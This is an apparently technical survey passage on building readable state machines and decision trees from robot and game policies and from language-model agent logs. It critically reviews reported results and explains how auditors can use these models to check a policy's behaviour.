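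| Opening | then e | then a | then b | then eb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| ea | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| eae | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The 0.09 appears twice because "eaeb" is both "ea" followed by "eb" and "eae" followed by "b".

If two openings leave an ideal machine in the same state, the same endings follow in the same proportions, and one row is a multiple of the other. The number of independent rows, called the rank, gives the number of states. Real counts are messier. The agent has reached a and not yet b after both "ea" and "eae", but their rows are not multiples of each other. So the method looks for an approximation

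$$H \approx WP$$

where $H$ is the Hankel matrix, $W$ has $m$ columns and $P$ has $m$ rows, for a machine with $m$ states. (This $P$ is unrelated to the grid model.) The transition weights for a proposition $\sigma$ are then

$$M_\sigma = W^{+} H_\sigma P^{+}$$

where $H_\sigma$ contains the frequencies of strings with $\sigma$ between the opening and the ending, and $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square. These weights don't have to add up to 1, and they contain nothing about obstacles, which never occur in the strings. That is why the researchers use them only as a prior.

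The same calculation helps to choose the number of states. It runs once for each size from 4 up to twice the number of propositions, and records the remaining error $c_F$ for a machine with $F$ states. In every task the researchers tried, the error fell by a factor of 10 to 100 when $F$ reached the correct number. The prior weight for $F$ states is therefore

$$-\log(c_F / c_{F-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a hundredfold drop gives a weight of 4.6 and a drop of 10% gives about 0.1. (The 2021 article prints the formula without the minus sign, which would give the correct size a negative weight, so the 2020 formula must be the intended one.)

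The upper limit on states excludes some machines. The maze has 11 propositions, so its limit is 22 states, but its full machine has 33. The layout forces one order of keys, so the demonstrations visit only a few of those 33 states, and the method can succeed with a smaller machine that covers that order.

### What the Bayesian version still takes as known

The Bayesian version drops the labels the 2019 network used, but it is given advance knowledge of how the agent moves, which the 2019 network learned.

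| Information | 2019 network | 2020 and 2021 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine state at each training step | Given | Inferred |
| Number of machine states | Given, through the labels | Inferred |
| Transition matrix | Learned | Learned |
| Reward | Learned | Learned |
| Effect of each action on the grid | Learned | Given |
| Propositions and where each is true | Given | Given |
| Discount factor | Learned | Given |

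The Bayesian version also assumes that sensors report the agent's position without error, that exactly one proposition is true at each cell, and that the reward depends only on the machine state.

Meeting these assumptions on a physical robot takes some engineering. For the lunchbox and cabinet tasks, a motion-capture system tracked the robot's hand and the objects and converted their positions into grid cells. Checking the cabinet, finding it unlocked and opening it all happen at nearly the same point in space, so the designers gave each proposition a separate cell. With this setup, the robot arm completed each task in 20 out of 20 runs. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for each success rate is about 83% to 100%.

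### The comparison with an LSTM

The Bayesian papers compare LVIN with the recurrent network mentioned earlier, an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units. A run succeeds if it satisfies the task's formula, and the success rates below come from test environments.

| Task | LVIN training runs | LSTM training runs | LVIN success | LSTM success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 500 | 15,000 | 99.97% | 64.00% |
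| Grid with three goals | 600 | 10,000 | 99.33% | 98.90% |
| Lunchbox | 500 | 9,000 | 99.94% | 82.44% |
| Cabinet | 550 | 6,000 | 100% | 89.58% |
| Driving | 500 | 6,000 | 100% | 58.60% |
| Maze with keys and doors | 800 | 6,000 | 100% | 0% |

LVIN did better on every task with far fewer demonstrations, but it took longer to train. On one consumer graphics card, training took about 1.4 hours for the two-goal grid and about 7.5 days for the maze, even though the maze has only 108 cells. If a correction required retraining, each attempt on the maze would take about another week.

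The success rates are impressive, but they don't show how much the readable state machine helps, because LVIN has several other advantages. It starts with an exact model of movement and plans with it, while the LSTM has to learn from examples how to get around an obstacle. Araki and colleagues note that the LSTM seemed to struggle with randomly placed obstacles, and that the two-goal grid had more of them. This would explain why the LSTM succeeded in 64% of runs with two goals but 98.55% with four. If remembering the order of the goals were the main difficulty, the four-goal grid should have been harder.

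The driving result probably has a similar explanation. In 2019 the plain value iteration network, a planner without memory, succeeded in 99.90% of driving runs. In the 2020 version of the task, an LSTM, which has memory, reached 58.60%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 2020 task was harder. Its lights change from red to green, and the car has to wait. Even so, planning seems to account for much of the difference.

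The case for the state machine is stronger in the lunchbox and maze tasks, where the same memoryless planner failed every run in 2019. That year's convolutional baseline is a better comparison than the LSTM for estimating what the matrix contributes to performance. It plans and keeps separate values for each machine state, and lacks only the matrix in its planning step. LVIN beat it by about 11 percentage points on the simulated lunchbox and 17 in the maze.

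LVIN also did better when it was given the movement model instead of having to learn it. Its success rate on the simulated lunchbox rose from 83.20% in 2019, with a learned model, to 99.94% in 2020, with a given one. Other parts of the method changed too, but the rise fits the earlier evidence that movement caused the failures.

The demonstrations also favour LVIN. The shortest-path algorithm that produced them followed a state machine translated from a temporal-logic formula, so there is always a correct state machine for LVIN to find. The researchers argue that LVIN would also find the best available explanation of demonstrations from other sources. That may be true, but human drivers hesitate, change their minds and respond to things that nobody listed as propositions, and none of the three papers trains on such demonstrations.

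### Finding the steps of a task in the demonstrations

A list of propositions is hard to supply when nobody has written down the steps of a task. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) derives the steps from the demonstrations. Its example task is building a tower with a red and a yellow block as the base and a green block on top. A clustering algorithm looks for arrangements that recur across demonstrations, such as the red block standing in its final position. It discards clusters that include starting arrangements and treats the rest as sub-goals.

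Each demonstration then becomes a sequence of sub-goals, and each state of the automaton is the set of sub-goals completed so far. Placing the red block and then the yellow one leads to the same state as placing them in the reverse order. The probability of a transition is its share of all demonstrated transitions out of the same state. If seven of ten people place the red block first and the other three place the yellow one, the transition for red gets a probability of 0.7 and the one for yellow gets 0.3.

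The automaton is quick to build and easy to read, but a reader could easily misunderstand its probabilities. The 0.7 describes the demonstrators' behavior. The robot always takes the most probable transition, so it places the red block first every time. The method also counts each sub-goal once per demonstration, so the automaton can't represent a step that the robot has to repeat. And it assumes that a separate controller can achieve each sub-goal, so the automaton doesn't show that controller's failures.

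### Emergent Neural Automaton Policies

Both approaches so far need either a grid with named propositions or measured object positions as input. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from camera images and the robot's joint or hand positions. Its method, ENAP, produces its own input symbols and state machine, and adds a neural network for precise movement.

An image encoder first turns each observation into a list of numbers. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance, then groups similar observations. Each group becomes one symbol, so a demonstration becomes a sequence of symbols and actions. A recurrent network summarises the history up to each moment as a vector of 64 numbers. Training makes these vectors useful for predicting the next action and symbol. It also keeps consecutive vectors similar while the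 symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when the symbol changes.

#### The L* algorithm

ENAP turns these histories into a state machine by adapting L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* treats two histories as leading to the same state if the system would respond the same way to any future inputs after either one. It assumes a teacher who can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks how the system responds to a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies a counterexample.

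Suppose that the unknown machine accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table, with 1 for accepted:

| History | Nothing further | Then a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 |

With only the "nothing further" column, the histories a and b look identical, so L* proposes a two-state machine. The teacher replies that this machine wrongly rejects bb. L* follows up this counterexample, finds that aa is accepted but ba is not, and adds the "then a" column to separate a from b. It continues until every next step leads to a state already in the table and no two histories in the same state behave differently. The final machine has four states, one for each combination of odd and even.

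A robot learning from recorded demonstrations has no teacher to query, so Pan and colleagues answer the queries by searching the demonstrations. For a membership query, the algorithm finds every moment whose history vector is close enough to a known state, and collects the actions and vectors that followed. If one of those vectors isn't close to any known state, it becomes a new state. For an equivalence query, the algorithm checks whether some path through the proposed machine reproduces the symbols of a test demonstration and comes close to its actions. If no path does, the algorithm uses the failed part of the demonstration as the counterexample.

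A small example in the paper uses two demonstrations, each a route across a 4 × 4 grid. Both start through cells 0, 4, 8 and 9. One continues through 13 and the other through 10, and they meet again at 14 before ending at 15. The first proposed machine fails at cell 8, and the second fails where the routes divide. The third follows one route correctly but fails where the other rejoins it. The fourth has a shared beginning, two branches and a shared ending, and explains both demonstrations.

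Classical L* can query any sequence, including ones that nobody would normally try, but this version can learn only from the demonstrations. If no demonstration shows what follows a given symbol in a given state, the ENAP machine has no transition for it.

#### The probabilistic Mealy machine and the residual network

The result is a probabilistic Mealy machine, meaning that its output depends on both the current state and the current input. "Probabilistic" means that the same state and input can lead to several next states. Each transition has a probability, calculated from its frequency in the demonstrations, and an average action $a_{\text{base}}$. LVIN's matrix contains no actions, so in this respect the ENAP machine describes behaviour more directly.

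An average action is too crude to fit a peg into a hole, so a residual network adds a correction:

$$\hat a_t = a_{\text{base}} + \pi_\psi(q_t, \phi(o_t), a_{\text{base}})$$

Here $q_t$ is the machine state, $\phi(o_t)$ is the encoded observation and $\pi_\psi$ is the residual network. The residual network remains unreadable, and this formula doesn't limit the size of its correction. Training alternates between building the machine with the encoder fixed and training the encoder and residual network with the machine fixed. Each change to the encoder can alter the clusters, so the symbols and states may change between rounds.

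### ENAP's results against large robot models

The main comparisons are with π0 and π0.5, vision-language-action models with more than three billion parameters each, and FLOWER, a smaller model of the same type with 947 million. In most of these tests, ENAP used the existing image encoder DINOv2 and had about 23 million parameters. In the two five-step tasks, it used FLOWER's encoder and had 571 million.

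| Task | Comparison model | Its success | ENAP's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes (simulated) | π0 | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| Insert a peg (simulated) | π0 | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Five steps in a fixed order (simulated) | FLOWER | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| Five steps, some depending on others (simulated) | FLOWER | 15.9% | 28.2% |
| Stack a Lego brick (real) | π0.5 | 58.82% | 88.24% |
| Sort coloured cans (real) | π0.5 | 76.47% | 94.12% |
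| Move a hanger (real) | π0.5 | 64.71% | 94.12% |

ENAP scored higher on all seven tasks, but the paper's claim of an improvement of at least 8 percentage points over such models is contradicted by its own results, which show gaps of 2.6 points for stacking cubes and 6.2 for the fixed sequence. On the first two tasks, a much smaller policy based on a mixture of Gaussian distributions also scored higher than π0, reaching 73.6% and 53.1%.

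Pan and colleagues don't state how many real-world trials they ran. All six percentages match whole numbers out of 17, such as 16/17 for 94.12% and 11/17 for 64.71%, so 17 trials per task is most likely, although a multiple of 17 would also fit. The Lego scores are harder to interpret because a brick that rests on top without locking in counts as half a success. A score of 88.24% could mean 15 complete successes, or 14 complete and two half successes.

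If each policy had 17 trials per task, neither of the other two real tasks shows a clear difference on its own. For two equally good policies, Fisher's exact test gives about a 9% chance of a gap at least as large as the one in the hanger task, and about 34% for the cans. Pooling the two tasks gives 32 successes out of 34 for ENAP and 24 out of 34 for π0.5, and the chance falls to about 2%. So ENAP was probably better on this set-up, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Each real task had only about 25 demonstrations, which may suit a small model better than one with billions of parameters.

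It is also unclear how much the state machine contributed. When ENAP used the encoder of a policy that already solved the task, its success at stacking cubes rose from 76.0% to 98.8%, so good features seem to matter a great deal. The paper's ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, vary the similarity threshold and the training losses, but none removes the state machine while keeping the encoder and the residual network.

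### What an auditor can read in an ENAP machine

An ENAP machine is harder to interpret than LVIN's matrix because nobody defined its symbols. A GPT language model generated the state names in the paper's diagrams, such as "Hold", from representative examples of each cluster. An auditor can't rely on such a name without looking through the images in the cluster, including those near its edge.

The diagrams may also differ from the state machine that controlled the robot, because Pan and colleagues regrouped the observations for the qualitative analysis, using another clustering algorithm, K-means, to remove noise. This makes the diagrams cleaner, but an auditor needs to see the state machine the robot actually used.

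In one Lego task, the brick could start in either of two places, and the machine had a branch after the grasp. The diagram correctly shows that the policy has two ways to continue, but not how it chooses between them, because the residual network's action leads to the next observation, which selects the branch. With six starting places, the machine had three branches, which grouped places along the same line of sight from the camera. Pan and colleagues see this as a sign that the representation is compact. The grouping could equally hide an important difference if two places look alike to the camera but only one is safe to reach into.

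The "Align" state has an arrow back to itself, and in the Lego task the robot used this loop to adjust the brick repeatedly until the image matched the next step. An auditor can see from the diagram that the robot can retry, and could then test how often it does so and whether it can continue indefinitely.

The machine's structure also depends on training choices. Different encoders produced different machines for the same peg task, and without the loss that separates phases, the machine broke up into many ambiguous transitions. Pan and colleagues list this sensitivity to settings as a limitation. An auditor should therefore ask for the machine from each training run, since a machine from an earlier run may divide the task differently.

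## Recovering a readable model from an existing policy

Auditors often have no say in training and have to build a readable model of the finished network, which researchers call extraction. The model they can build depends on their access. If they have the network's parameters, they can record its internal activity as it runs. If they can only send it situations, they see which actions it chooses. For a language-model agent on someone else's servers, they may have only logs of past runs.

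Unlike LVIN's matrix, an extracted model plays no part in choosing the policy's actions. Where the model and the network disagree, the robot follows the network, so an auditor has to measure their agreement, or fidelity, before relying on the model.

### Turning a recurrent network into a state machine

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each number can take any value in a range, so the network hardly ever returns to exactly the same hidden state, and a list of its states would never end. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, get around this by rounding the memory to a limited set of values. Their method works as follows:

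1. Run the policy and record its hidden state and its summary of the observation at every step.
2. Train two autoencoders on the recordings, one for hidden states and one for observations. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs it. Here each unit in the bottleneck can only output −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that everything it remembers and observes passes through them.
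4. If the policy now performs worse, train it to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run it again, give each distinct combination of bottleneck values a name, and tabulate which state follows which under each observation.
6. Merge states that behave alike, a step known as minimization.

The rounding needs some care because the usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so a unit's output is rarely close to 0. Koul and colleagues instead use $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, which has zero slope at $x = 0$, so a wider range of inputs rounds to 0.

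The result is a Moore machine, in which each state always produces the same action, whereas the output of ENAP's Mealy machine also depends on the current input. A bottleneck of 64 three-valued units has about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ possible settings, but the game-playing policies that Koul and colleagues studied visited at most 2,621 of them.

The method was first tested on networks for which the correct machine was known. One network had learned by imitation to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the same rule as in the L* example. With 16 bottleneck units, it visited 316 distinct states, which merged into the correct four. With 8 units, accuracy fell to 96% and the merged machine had 115 states. An auditor who gets an unexpectedly large machine should therefore try a wider bottleneck before concluding that the policy is complicated.

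The harder test used six Atari video games, with policies trained by reinforcement learning. These are the results for one pair of bottleneck sizes:

| Game | Original score | Score after rounding | Score after retraining | States | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 | 4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 | 33 |
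| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 |

Four policies kept their full score. The Breakout policy lost 45% of its score and the Space Invaders policy lost 27%, even after retraining. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare moments that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, a player must press the fire button to continue. The rounded policy never presses it, so the game times out.

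This error is awkward for an audit because the autoencoders learn least about the rarest situations, which may be the ones an auditor is looking for. The eight-state Breakout machine is small enough to study by hand, but it plays much worse than the original network.

Some of the machines revealed things that are hard to see by watching the games. The Bowling machine has a single observation symbol, so its actions don't depend on what is on the screen. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions. The Freeway policy goes up at every step.

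### What minimization hides

Two of the same researchers, Koul and Fern, later came to doubt the last step. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found it very hard to work out what the states of a minimized machine stood for. They show four Pong frames that all lead into the same state, although a person would see four different situations. Minimization preserves the machine's recorded behaviour, but it merges situations regardless of whether a reader would see anything in common between them.

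Gaps in the table probably make this worse. Before minimization, one of their Pong machines has 383 states and 369 observation symbols, so its table has 141,327 cells. Every state has only one successor, so the runs can have filled only a small fraction of those cells. The minimization algorithm, from 1959, allows for gaps, so it can treat an empty cell as having whatever value permits a merge. With so few cells filled, little prevents two states with the same action from merging. The minimized Pong machines have three or four states, close to the game's three actions.

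That weakens Koul and colleagues' 2018 conclusion that the Pong policy needs no memory. They drew it because each observation in the minimized machine leads to the same state regardless of the previous state. But if most observations occur at only one point in the game, a rule based on the current observation will fit the recordings whether or not the network uses its memory. A policy that ignores the screen and replays a fixed list of moves will also fit them.

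Danesh and colleagues instead start from the large state machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace each unbranched run of states with a single arrow labelled with the run's length, unroll loops that the policy passes through once, and combine parallel arrows between two states. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on what the policy observes. One Bowling machine had 630 states and only five decision points.

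One way to find out what drives a decision is to take two observations that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference in the autoencoder's output before rounding. The contributions add up exactly to that difference. In Pong, the simplified diagram had one decision point, at the start of each round, and the two observations that led to different branches were almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each.

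Danesh and colleagues then used what they call functional pruning to check whether such decisions affect the score. They removed one branch at a time, made the machine take the most common branch instead, and played the game again. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they left the branch out.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 |
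| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 |
| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 |

None of the seven Atari games studied had a decision point left after pruning. A fixed sequence of moves scored about as well as the full policy, which is possible because these versions of the games are deterministic. CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, starts differently each time, and two decisions survived pruning. They make sense, since the cart changes direction according to the speed and angle of the pole.

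An auditor should treat a pruned machine as the result of an experiment; the drawing before pruning describes the network better. The original Pong network still branches on the ball's position, and that branch could matter in a changed game. Similarly, if a policy had a branch for pedestrians but none appeared in the test runs, pruning would remove that branch without lowering the score.

The method has so far produced readable diagrams mainly for predictable environments. The machine extracted for Lunar Lander kept 230 decision points, and when Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with added randomness, most of the states appeared in only some of the runs. They suggest that the quantization may need improving, or that the networks store many separate routines and pick the nearest match. In the second case, the policy would contain no small machine for any extraction method to find.

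### Copying a network into a decision tree

An auditor who can't see inside a network can still ask it what it would do. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, uses the answers to train a decision tree. It applies data set aggregation with the network in the role of the expert:

1. Run the network and record each state it reaches and the action it takes there.
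2. Draw a training set from all the data so far, picking states more often if a wrong action there would be costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Run this tree in the environment and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up the network's action in each of those states, add the new pairs to the data, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

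The weight in step 2 is the gap between the network's expected return from a state and the return after the worst possible action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a car on an empty road has action values of 10, 9.8 and 9.7 for its three options. The weight is the highest value minus the lowest, or 0.3. At the edge of a cliff the values are 10, 4 and 0, so the weight is 10. If the runs visited both states equally often, the cliff would appear in the training set about 33 times as often as the empty road, and the tree would use its limited number of branches to choose the right action at the cliff.

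| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy version of Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The CartPole tree has one test and two actions. Trees like this are well suited to automatic checking, and Bastani and colleagues proved properties of several of them. The Atari Pong tree has 385 leaves, too many for a person to understand as a whole, but a person can still follow the path to a single decision. Without the weights, the tree needed 7,967 nodes to play equally well.

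#### What VIPER requires from the auditor

Calculating the weights requires action values, which reinforcement learning often provides and behaviour cloning doesn't. If the network only gives action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of those probabilities as action values. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 then give a weight of about 4.6, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give about 0.3.

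VIPER's use of action probabilities to set weights is based on a theory of reinforcement learning in which better actions get higher probabilities. This is harder to defend for an imitation-learned policy, whose probabilities reflect how consistent the demonstrators were. If every demonstrator put the cup down with the handle facing left, the network will be almost certain about the handle, and VIPER will give this harmless habit a large weight. It would give a small weight to a dangerous moment that the demonstrators handled in several different ways.

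The tree also needs inputs that a person can understand. The Atari Pong network took images as input, while its tree received quantities such as the ball's position and speed, which other software had extracted. Training also requires letting the early, bad trees act, which does little harm in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real robot.

#### A good tree may be a poor description

In an example from Bastani and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The network goes left, turns off just before the end and collects a reward. A policy that always goes left copies every move except the turn and gets no reward, while one that always goes right copies almost none of the moves but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

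The policy that always goes right loses much less return than the other, and VIPER tries to reduce lost return. That objective makes sense for an engineer who plans to use the tree in place of the network. But an auditor who read that policy would conclude that the agent goes right, when the network goes left. The returns in the table above have the same limitation, since two policies can both score 21 at Pong and move the paddle quite differently.

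The toy Pong tree shows that the difference can matter for safety. Bastani and colleagues found a starting position from which the tree could miss the ball, although the original network did not. They fixed the tree, but they note that the network may have other undiscovered faults. If the robot will run the network, an auditor who finds a fault in the tree has to test the network in the same situation, and finding no faults in the tree doesn't show that the network has none.

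#### Trees for traffic, and policies with memory

Bewley and colleagues built their traffic trees to reverse-engineer a controller rather than replace it, which is closer to what an auditor wants. They derived many candidate features from the simulator's state and let the tree-growing algorithm choose among them. The chosen features suggest what the controller responds to but don't prove it, because if two features usually rise and fall together, the algorithm may pick the one the controller doesn't use.

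All of these trees lack memory. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, which introduced the state machines with a small controller in each mode, trains them by adaptive teaching. The teacher, here an optimization program, searches for action sequences that work well from particular starting situations. To train the student, which is the state machine, the method estimates which mode was active at each moment of the teacher's runs, then fits the controllers and the rules for switching between them. The teacher then searches for sequences that still work well but are closer to what the student can reproduce, and the two steps repeat.

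One task is to drive a car out of a space between two parked cars. The teacher might find a different sequence of moves for each gap. A state machine can represent all these sequences as one loop of driving forwards and backwards, which also works for a tighter gap that needs more repetitions.

Adaptive teaching works because the teacher adjusts its behaviour to be easier to describe. An auditor can't apply it directly to a finished network, because that network's behaviour is fixed. The method is useful if the developer is willing to replace the network with the state machine, which then becomes the policy, so there is no question of fidelity.

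### Building a state machine from logs

Logs of a policy's runs contain no examples of what it would never do, so any set of logs fits both a machine that accepts only the recorded runs and a single-state machine that accepts everything. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone can't, in general, identify the machine that produced them. Every method for learning from logs therefore relies on some rule for when to treat two histories as the same.

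The usual starting point is a prefix tree. It has a branch for each distinct sequence of events, and runs that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. Suppose that 100 runs of a coding agent all begin with a search. The agent can then edit a file or run the tests, and after an edit it often searches again. The tree has a separate state for each of these searches:

| State in the prefix tree | Visits | Followed by an edit | Followed by a test run |
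|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Search after one edit | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| Search after two edits | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Alergia, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, merges two states if the difference between their next steps could be due to chance. If the states have $n_1$ and $n_2$ visits, and a given event follows $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, they pass the test when

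$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1} - \frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

The auditor chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller value leads to more merging. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the square root at the front is about 1.36.

The share of edits is 0.90 after the first search and 0.25 after the search that follows one edit. The difference of 0.65 exceeds the limit of 0.31, so Alergia keeps the two states separate. For the searches after one and two edits, the difference of 0.06 is within the limit of 0.51, so this comparison passes. Alergia then makes the same comparison for every other event, for the chance that the run ends, and for the states that come next. If all of these pass, it merges the two search states.

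The coding agent then has two search states, which Alergia finds without having them specified in advance. An edit follows 90% of the time when the agent is looking for something to change, and 26% of the time when it is checking a change.

The test is weak when data are scarce. If one state has 100 visits and the other has four, the limit is 0.81, so almost any two states will merge. Suppose an agent deletes files in 2% of cases after one history and in 20% after another. With 100 visits to each state, Alergia would merge them and the model would show only their average deletion rate, which could easily hide a rare but dangerous habit. The auditor would need about 230 visits to each state to separate them.

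#### Sorting free text into events

Building a readable model from a language-model agent's log first requires turning its commands, tool calls and pages of text into a short list of events. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. The language model proposes categories for the actions and their results across all runs, combines categories that mean the same thing, and then labels every step. The Alergia algorithm builds a Markov chain from the labels, with a label on each state and a probability on each arrow.

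Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested this on a security-testing agent, with 20 runs of up to 20 turns for each task. One of the resulting chains had 57 states but drew on at most 400 steps, about seven per state, so most of its probabilities must be very rough. Keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced this chain to seven states. The smaller chain shows clearly how the agent succeeds, but an auditor studying failures would need a different selection. They also tried merging groups of states that lead back to one another, and point out that this can hide an important step. Danesh and colleagues had the same complaint about minimization.

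### A state machine for language-model agents

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the log-based approach. It used twelve public collections of agent logs, each containing 184 to 8,337 runs, that covered coding, web browsing, customer service and the use of desktop and mobile software. Fixed rules turn each message into an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called.

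Their merging rule is much simpler than Alergia's. It merges all prefix-tree states that the agent reached by the same activity, then drops most transitions that occurred only once. The three searches in the example above would become one state, followed by an edit 62% of the time. That figure is wrong for both the first search and the later ones.

The machines have only 7 to 43 states because the rule creates one state per activity plus a starting state. An agent with 42 activities therefore gets 43 states, however simple or complicated its behaviour is. The researchers also report that the machine had the same size for every random split of the data, as expected under this rule.

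The paper reports a machine for SWE-agent, a coding agent, that is 2,380 times smaller than the result of RPNI, an older algorithm. This comparison needs some care because RPNI is designed to use negative examples, which the logs don't contain, and it hit a two-minute time limit with 59,510 states. An earlier web article on the same study, also titled *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), gives 59,510 as the size of the prefix tree before any merging, so RPNI had apparently merged nothing when its time ran out. The article also calls the smaller machine minimal, a claim the paper no longer makes.

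Alergia is a fairer comparison. On the web-browsing logs it produced 149 states, while the simple rule produced 25. On one set of safety logs, both methods produced 15.

#### Replaying runs and predicting failures

Cho and colleagues test a machine by replaying runs that were not used to build it and measuring the share of steps for which it has a matching transition. This share, the replay fitness, was at least 0.997 on all twelve collections, so new runs rarely contain a pair of consecutive activities that the machine lacks. The machines also rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled activities in the eight collections where the researchers tried this, which shows that the high fitness doesn't come from accepting activities in any order.

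Replay fitness did not help find failures, though. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, was about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Failed runs go through the same transitions as successful ones, but in different proportions.

The researchers did much better with features calculated for each state, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred there. They added measures of how improbable the run's transitions were. A classifier trained on these features reached the following scores on runs it had not seen:

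| Logs | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (telecoms) | 43 | 0.941 |
| Web browsing | 25 | 0.903 |
| Safety benchmark | 15 | 0.894 |
| Desktop software | 25 | 0.890 |
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 25 | 0.799 |

These scores are useful, but the state machine accounts for only part of them. Message lengths and error counts come from the logs, and the machine only groups them by activity. Cho and colleagues compared the machine's features with a full set of features taken directly from the activity sequences, using the SWE-agent logs and the same type of classifier. The machine's features scored 0.813 and the sequence features scored 0.793. According to the web article, the strongest single sign of success was whether the agent ever submitted its work, which can be checked without a state machine.

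The study also includes a monitor that raises an alarm if a run keeps looping. On SWE-agent, the alarm came 32% of the way through a run on average. The monitor caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been right almost as often. If an operator stopped every run that raised an alarm, 1,000 such runs would lose about 132 of their 157 successes, along with about 805 of their 843 failures.

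#### How little history the machine keeps

Each state in these machines records only the last activity. Cho and colleagues found their machine practically equivalent, for predicting the next step, to a bigram model, a table of how often each activity follows another. On the SWE-agent logs, the machine's uncertainty about the next activity is equivalent to a choice between 2.1 equally likely options. A model that uses the last seven activities reduces this to 1.6, so the earlier history contains information that the machine discards.

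This matters for many requirements, such as that a service agent must check a customer's identity before it issues a refund. If the agent always writes to the customer just before the refund, the machine is in the same state whether or not the check took place. The grid-only planner in the kitchen had the same problem, because its state didn't record whether the agent already had the milk. The symbols also omit details. A refund of 10 dollars and one of 10,000 are the same activity if both use the same tool.

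Using more history can make failure prediction slightly worse. When the researchers based their measures of improbability on the last two activities instead of one, the average AUROC fell by 0.021. Longer histories divide the same data among more cases. An auditor with a specific requirement can avoid this by adding only the relevant fact, such as "identity checked", to the activity names.

Cho and colleagues also built a machine from the combined customer-service logs of four language models, and it replayed each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the combined machine contains nearly every transition that any of the four models made. A better test is to build a machine from one model's runs and test it on another's, which gave an average fitness of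 0.96 to 0.99. That still supports their view, at least for which activities follow one another. The models may nevertheless differ in safety, since they may take the same dangerous step at very different rates.

### How much access is enough

Logs are enough to show what a policy has done and how often, provided the situations of interest occur in them many times. Using them takes little computation; Cho and colleagues' machines took at most 110 milliseconds to build. But an auditor can't learn from logs what the policy would do in a situation that never came up, and depends on whoever decided which runs to keep.

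To find out how a policy behaves in unfamiliar situations, the auditor has to be able to query it. If the policy has no memory and a few measured quantities can describe its inputs, queries and a good simulator are enough for most purposes, and access to the parameters adds little. The simulator matters almost as much as the queries, because without one the auditor can only label recorded situations, and the tree will be unreliable outside them.

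Policies with memory are harder to query because the auditor has to supply a whole history instead of one situation. Comparing the network's actions after two different histories can show that it remembers something, but finding everything it keeps track of would take a very large number of such pairs, so access to its internal activity is worth asking for. But the results so far come from small recurrent networks, with the clearest from games that play out the same way every time. None of these studies extracts a readable state machine from a robot policy as large as the Toyota Research Institute's, so an auditor of such a policy can't count on getting one even with full access.

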